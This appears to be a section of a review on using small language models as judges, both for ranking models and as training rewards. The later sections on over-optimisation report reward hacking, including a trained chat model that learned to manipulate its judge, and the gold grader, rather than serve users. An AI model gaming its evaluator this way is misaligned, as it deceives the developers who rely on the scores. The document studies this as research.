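Later comparisons by size suggest that small models trained as judges rank models almost as well as larger ones do. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) reports the correlation between each judge's overall model scores and reference scores, averaged over four benchmarks. It was 0.905 for the 1.5B judge, 0.948 for the 7B judge and 0.963 for the 32B judge. Qwen2.5 7B, a general chat model, reached 0.874.

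In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), the newer 7B judge was nearly as accurate as the 32B judge on single verdicts (78.0% compared with 80.9%). Its ranking of models was noticeably further from the reference ranking, with a rank difference of 10.8 compared with 8.6.

Other tests found larger gaps. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) had four judges rank ten models using 1,573 prompts from areas such as law, medicine and coding, some not in English. Agreement with Chatbot Arena was about 10% lower for Llama 3.1 405B than for GPT-4o, and about 20% lower for Llama 3.1 70B. This measure of agreement counts only pairs of models that both rankings separate with confidence, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlations in JuStRank.

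A judge's size may also matter more outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a test in which some judges with about 100 billion parameters ranked models almost as people did, while the rankings of some others correlated rather weakly with the human ranking.

The most direct recent test shows that a judge whose single verdicts are poor can't be assumed to rank models well. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five proprietary judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine models. Before the main test, they predicted that agreement on single verdicts would be low but that the median rank correlation would exceed 0.8. Agreement was low, as predicted, but the median correlation was 0.67.

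In the table, kappa measures agreement with single votes. People preferred one model at least 60% of the time in 23 of the model pairs. The last column shows how many of these 23 pairs the judge reliably ranked in the same order as people did, with at most 100 verdicts per pair.

| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation | Pairs recovered, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 |
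| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 7 |

Nine models make 36 pairs. Flash-Lite and Haiku ordered two of the pairs differently from people, Sonnet and Opus six, and Luna 15. Kappa is low for all five judges partly because Han and Kim counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, while their human votes included no ties.

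Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts per pair for the 22 pairs they recovered. Eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes, so these judges gave steadier results than individual voters. Luna favoured Anthropic's models over others by 24.5 points more than people did, a bias far too large for its weak verdicts to offset.

Anthropic's Haiku and Google's Flash-Lite, the two cheaper judges, agreed with people better than the larger Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may weigh correctness more heavily than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. Extra reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since Haiku ran without reasoning and Flash-Lite with very little, while Sonnet and Opus reasoned briefly. Luna also ran without reasoning, which may have contributed to its poor result.

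None of the five judges has a published size, and Han and Kim dropped a planned open model from the study. So the experiment shows that a cheap judge can rank models well, but not that a 4B or 8B reasoning judge would. Nine models are also too few for precise correlations.

People who lack human votes often check a ranking by repeating it with a second judge. This helped only when one of the judges was bad. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 of 23 pairs and was right on seven of them. When Haiku also had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so checking one judge against the other didn't help.

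Close pairs cause many of the differences between judges. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that the comparisons on which judges are most inconsistent are often the least important for recovering a human ranking. That is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models, but less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

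### When the judge is weaker than the models it judges

A small judge often has to evaluate models that are better than it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can rank the better of two models lower. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 70 right and another 10, and model B gets the same 70 right and another 20. A differs from the key only on its extra 10 right answers, so it scores 90. B differs on 20, so it scores 80 despite answering more questions correctly.

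Real models don't overlap this neatly, but the effect also appears in practice. When Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 79% of its answers were correct, but the resulting ranking of the ten leading models was badly out of order.

One remedy is to have people label a small sample and use it to correct the judge. Let $s$ be the true mark for an answer, 1 or 0, and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's mark. With $N$ answers that only the judge has marked and $n$ that people have marked too, the corrected score is

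$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum \tilde{s} \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum (s - \tilde{s})$$

For example, a judge might pass 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, it passes 82% and people pass 75%, so the judge is too lenient by 7 points and the corrected score is 73%. This correction removes the bias on average, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how large the bias is.

Dorner and colleagues then asked what share of human labels the judge can save compared with using human labels alone. In a refined version of this method that adjusts the judge's weight, the share is at most $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true marks and the judge's marks. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same kind of data can do better, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

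Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

Agreement can be high without being informative. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time but saves no labels. A judge with the same 90% agreement that makes half its mistakes by passing wrong answers and half by failing right ones would save about 20% of the labels.

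In pairwise comparisons, the model's score is its win rate, which is often lower than the judge's accuracy. When it is, the theorem doesn't apply, but the $\rho^2$ limit still does. If the true win rate is 55% and the judge's errors favour neither model, a judge with 85% accuracy could save up to 49% of the labels. That limit falls to 38% at 81% accuracy and 9% at 65%. Dorner and colleagues found similar limits with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where the possible saving came close to half for some models but never exceeded half.

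When a score must be unbiased, a small judge of stronger models can therefore supplement human labels but not replace them. A developer also needs new labels for each model, because a judge may be too lenient with one and too strict with another. The theorem limits how few human labels are enough to guarantee a correct ranking. Uncorrected rankings can still be accurate, and JuStRank shows that many are fairly good.

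The limit on label savings is higher when judging is easier than answering, as it may be when the judge marks solutions against an answer key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the correction method could save up to three quarters of the labels. On MMLU, it saved more than half when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, but a small judge is usually weaker than the model it evaluates.

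### Calibration on a few human labels

Researchers can also use human labels to adjust a small judge's scores directly. *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Llama 3.1 compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The paper doesn't give the model's size, but it ran on an ordinary laptop, so it was probably the 8B model.

The judge scores two answers from 1 to 10. Each score is then multiplied by a weight for the model that wrote the answer, and the higher product wins. The weights come from a sample of human preferences. If people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, A's weight must be at least 1.5 times B's. Among all the weights that satisfy such conditions, the method chooses the most even set, which is the one with the highest entropy:

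$$\max_p \; -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the judge gives A's answer a 6 and B's answer an 8, the weighted scores are 3.6 and 3.2, so A wins despite its lower raw score.

Daynauth and colleagues tested the method on two features of a to-do list app: a daily pep talk and recommendations for organising tasks. They collected 360 human comparisons for each feature. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking. G-Eval and GPTScorer are judging methods based on GPT-4.

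| Method | Pep talks | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| SLMEval | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| G-Eval with explanations | 0.41 | −0.55 |
| GPTScorer | 0.35 | −0.15 |

On pep talks, the calibrated small judge's ranking was slightly closer to the human ranking than G-Eval's. On recommendations, it was much closer than either baseline. G-Eval's ranking correlated negatively with the human ranking, and GPTScorer's barely correlated with it.

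The comparison favours SLMEval because only the small judge received human preferences for these models. GPT-4 might have improved as much with the same adjustment. The weights are also nearly a human ranking of the models, so they could account for much of the correlation even if the judge's scores added little. Ranking the models by their weights alone would test this, but the main results don't include that test.

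On FairEval, a public benchmark, SLMEval matched human preferences 58.8% of the time. GPTScorer reached 52.7%, and a more elaborate GPT-4 method reached 62.5% but cost about 30 times as much as SLMEval. Daynauth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow application. SLMEval also can't rank a new model from the judge's scores alone, because the model has no weight until people have compared some of its answers.

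Other methods try to model the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's score by accounting for the rates at which a judge passes bad answers and fails good ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) combines 20 judges, including small ones such as Mistral 7B, and allows for systematic differences between them.

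A simpler use of human labels is to choose the judge. Han and Kim recommend a small labelled set for this, because extra verdicts from a badly matched judge did little to fix the ranking it produced. The set should include answers from the models the developer wants to rank, since a judge that is fair to one group of models may be biased towards a model in another.

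## Small judges used to train other models

When a judge is used to train a model, its scores change the answers that the model writes next. The model generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, even if the judge scored them wrongly. A judging error that is too rare to matter on a leaderboard, where the answers are fixed, can therefore become common in training.

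Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an idealised version of training that shows how this happens. It multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with the judge's score $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}$$

Here $t$ is the strength of the training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a 9 from the judge, while all the others get a 6. A test on fixed answers would show an error rate of 0.1%. But training would raise the share of bad answers in the model's output to 2% at $t = 1$, 29% at $t = 2$ and 89% at $t = 3$.

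As on a leaderboard, a judge's random errors do less harm than its consistent ones. Random errors mostly slow training down, but the model being trained can learn the consistent ones.

### Why a larger model stands in for people

Researchers have to score a model's answers at many points during training to see whether it is really improving, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then used those to train a chatbot.

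The small reward models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell. This decline is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the original ones, the gold score in reinforcement learning roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage from the reward model's errors. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original answers brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early.

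The gold model is usually much larger than the judge under test. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper, explains that this difference in size imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a single model judges more consistently than a group of people, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even when they are wrong. A chatbot that learns to exploit the gold model's errors therefore appears to have improved.

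### Qwen 3 judges trained on GPT-oss's scores

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare judges with and without reasoning. GPT-oss 120B, the gold model, scored answers from 0 to 9. Qwen 3 judges learned from about 164,000 examples to predict those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to reproduce GPT-oss's reasoning, then went through a final stage of reinforcement learning.

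The table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-oss (Krippendorff's alpha) on 738 other examples.

| Judge | Untrained, no reasoning | Untrained, reasoning | Trained, no reasoning | Trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 4B | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 8B | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 14B | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.88 | not tested |

Reasoning helped the untrained judges, except for the 1.7B model, which often skipped it. Reasoning made almost no difference once the judges were trained. Size mattered little from 4B upwards.

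Liu and colleagues then used the trained judges to train three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen 3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Training with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, half of which only ran the judge.

Most of the chat models eventually received scores close to the maximum of 9 from the judge used to train them, whichever judge that was. GPT-oss's scores for the same models depended on whether the training judge reasoned. With judges that didn't reason, GPT-oss's scores rose and then fell, even with the 14B judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall and raised the peak. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, GPT-oss's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to prevent a decline, but the decline was milder than with the 1.7B judge that didn't reason.

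### Agreement on fixed answers didn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues also trained several variants of these judges. One received rubrics written by GPT-oss, and others learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying GPT-oss's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-oss | GPT-oss's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
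| 8B, copied reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, own reasoning | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 4B, own reasoning | 0.851 | Rose, then fell |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the 4B judge with copied reasoning, which was near the bottom of the table, appeared to succeed. With 738 examples, the margin of error is nearly 0.02, so the test couldn't distinguish between some of these judges.

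Longer reasoning also gave better results. An 8B judge that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens led to a worse decline than one that used 200, and both did worse than the judge that used 982. Prompting Qwen 3 4B to reason, without training it as a judge, is unlikely to help much. Its own scores for the chat models rose quickly, but GPT-oss's scores for them improved only slightly.

### High scores that the answers didn't deserve

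The reasoning judges' apparent success was misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the model had learned to earn high scores by manipulating the judge instead of serving the user. The manipulation also worked on GPT-oss, even though its prompt included an instruction to give manipulative answers very low scores. Rewriting the prompt to address this didn't help.

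GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did no better as a judge. Arena-Hard-V2 tests chatbots on difficult and creative requests, and GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The table shows the scores of two Llama 3.1 8B models trained with small reasoning judges, and of two much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
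| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with an 8B pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a 4B pointwise judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The Qwen chat models didn't reach the same level on this test, so the effect also depends on the model in training.

Copying GPT-oss's reasoning may have given the small judges its weaknesses too. A chat model that learned to exploit the small judge would also mislead GPT-oss. The other judges had different weaknesses, so GPT-oss detected when a chat model exploited them. This would explain why only copied reasoning appeared to work, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. The slow improvement early in training may have been real, but no human ratings confirm it.

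A judge used in training can't also measure the result, because its scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. For the same reason, its scores don't show when to stop training. A separate judge can detect some of the damage, as GPT-oss did for the judges without reasoning, but it may miss the same flaws as the training judge. The same problem can affect leaderboards, where a model that learned to exploit one judge may rank higher than it should when another judge scores it.

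### Tests with known right answers

Experiments on school mathematics problems don't need a gold model, because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on such problems. The reward came from judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning.

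The table shows what happened to the 1.5B model over 150 steps. The second column is the chance that the judge initially scored a right solution above a wrong one.

| Judge | Ranks right above wrong | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
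| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Training with even the best judge produced no lasting improvement. When Wang rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the model could have learned more from a better reward. The 0.5B model improved too little with that reward to support the same conclusion.

Training tended to fool more accurate judges less. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, the correlation between the judge's initial accuracy and how badly training fooled it was −0.69, though the margin of error was wide (−0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy on fixed answers can therefore identify a clearly bad judge, even if it couldn't separate Liu and colleagues' closely matched judges.

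Size predicted accuracy poorly across model families. With the 0.5B model, accuracy stayed at 33% under Qwen2.5 7B but fell to 30% under Llama 3.1 8B and 21% under the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B.

A judge much larger than the model it trains isn't necessarily safe either. Qwen2.5 3B was six times the size of the 0.5B model it trained, but that training fooled it 2.6 times sooner than training the 1.5B model fooled Qwen2.5 7B, which was only five times that model's size. Wang also cites a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which the judge was weaker than the model in training, as small judges usually are. Weakening that judge further made the model exploit it sooner.

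These experiments used one task, short training runs and judges that didn't reason. They don't show how a 4B or 8B reasoning judge would do on the same problems.

### Detailed rubrics

A small judge may do better when it checks specific requirements instead of giving one overall score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. The judge, either Qwen2.5 3B or GPT-oss 20B, decided whether an answer met each criterion. GPT-oss 120B then graded the trained models. The table shows their average scores, out of 100, over four test sets.

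| Judge and prompt | Qwen2.5 1.5B after training | Qwen 3 1.7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3B judge, explanation first | 27.0 | 41.2 |
| 3B judge, verdict first | 29.7 | 42.1 |
| 20B judge, explanation first | 28.9 | 41.5 |
| 20B judge, verdict first | 28.6 | 42.0 |

When the judges gave their verdict before their explanation, the 3B judge was as useful as the 20B one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a poor explanation first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

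More accurate judges did not always train better models. When GPT-oss 20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings tested, but the models trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, which gives GRPO more training signal.

These scores may overstate the improvement, because the final grader also used rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, compared training judges with a panel of three frontier judges. Stronger training judges reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model.

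### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection puts less pressure on a judge, because the model that writes the answers doesn't change. If one answer in 1,000 exploits an error in the judge, the chance that at least one of 16 answers does so is 1.6%. It reaches 63% with 1,000 answers. For a choice among $n$ answers, the KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and about 10 for 60,000.

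Over-optimisation also occurs in best-of-N selection, where Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually falls, but it takes many more answers than most users would sample. At ordinary sample sizes, adding more answers usually helps. In the medical and scientific tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. Their judges had 20 and 30 billion parameters, but TIR-Judge's results on contest problems show that a judge with 8 billion can also help.

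More training data for the judge raises the best achievable gain only slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70B model and had them choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises that term by only 40%. The researchers didn't test human preferences or train a chatbot with these reward models.

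Accuracy matters more directly for selection than for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, but can be worse for training than a less accurate one. The differences between its scores may be too small for the model being trained to learn much from them.

Malik and colleagues found a similar split in real reward models. Some did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N selection but lagged when used for reinforcement learning. The ones that lagged had started from a different model than the one they were training, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Among six better-matched reward models, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the models they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

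For best-of-N selection, a developer can test a small judge on a sample of human-labelled answers, as long as they come from the same model whose answers the judge will rank. During training, the model's answers change and the sample goes out of date, so the developer needs new human labels, or problems with known answers, throughout the run.
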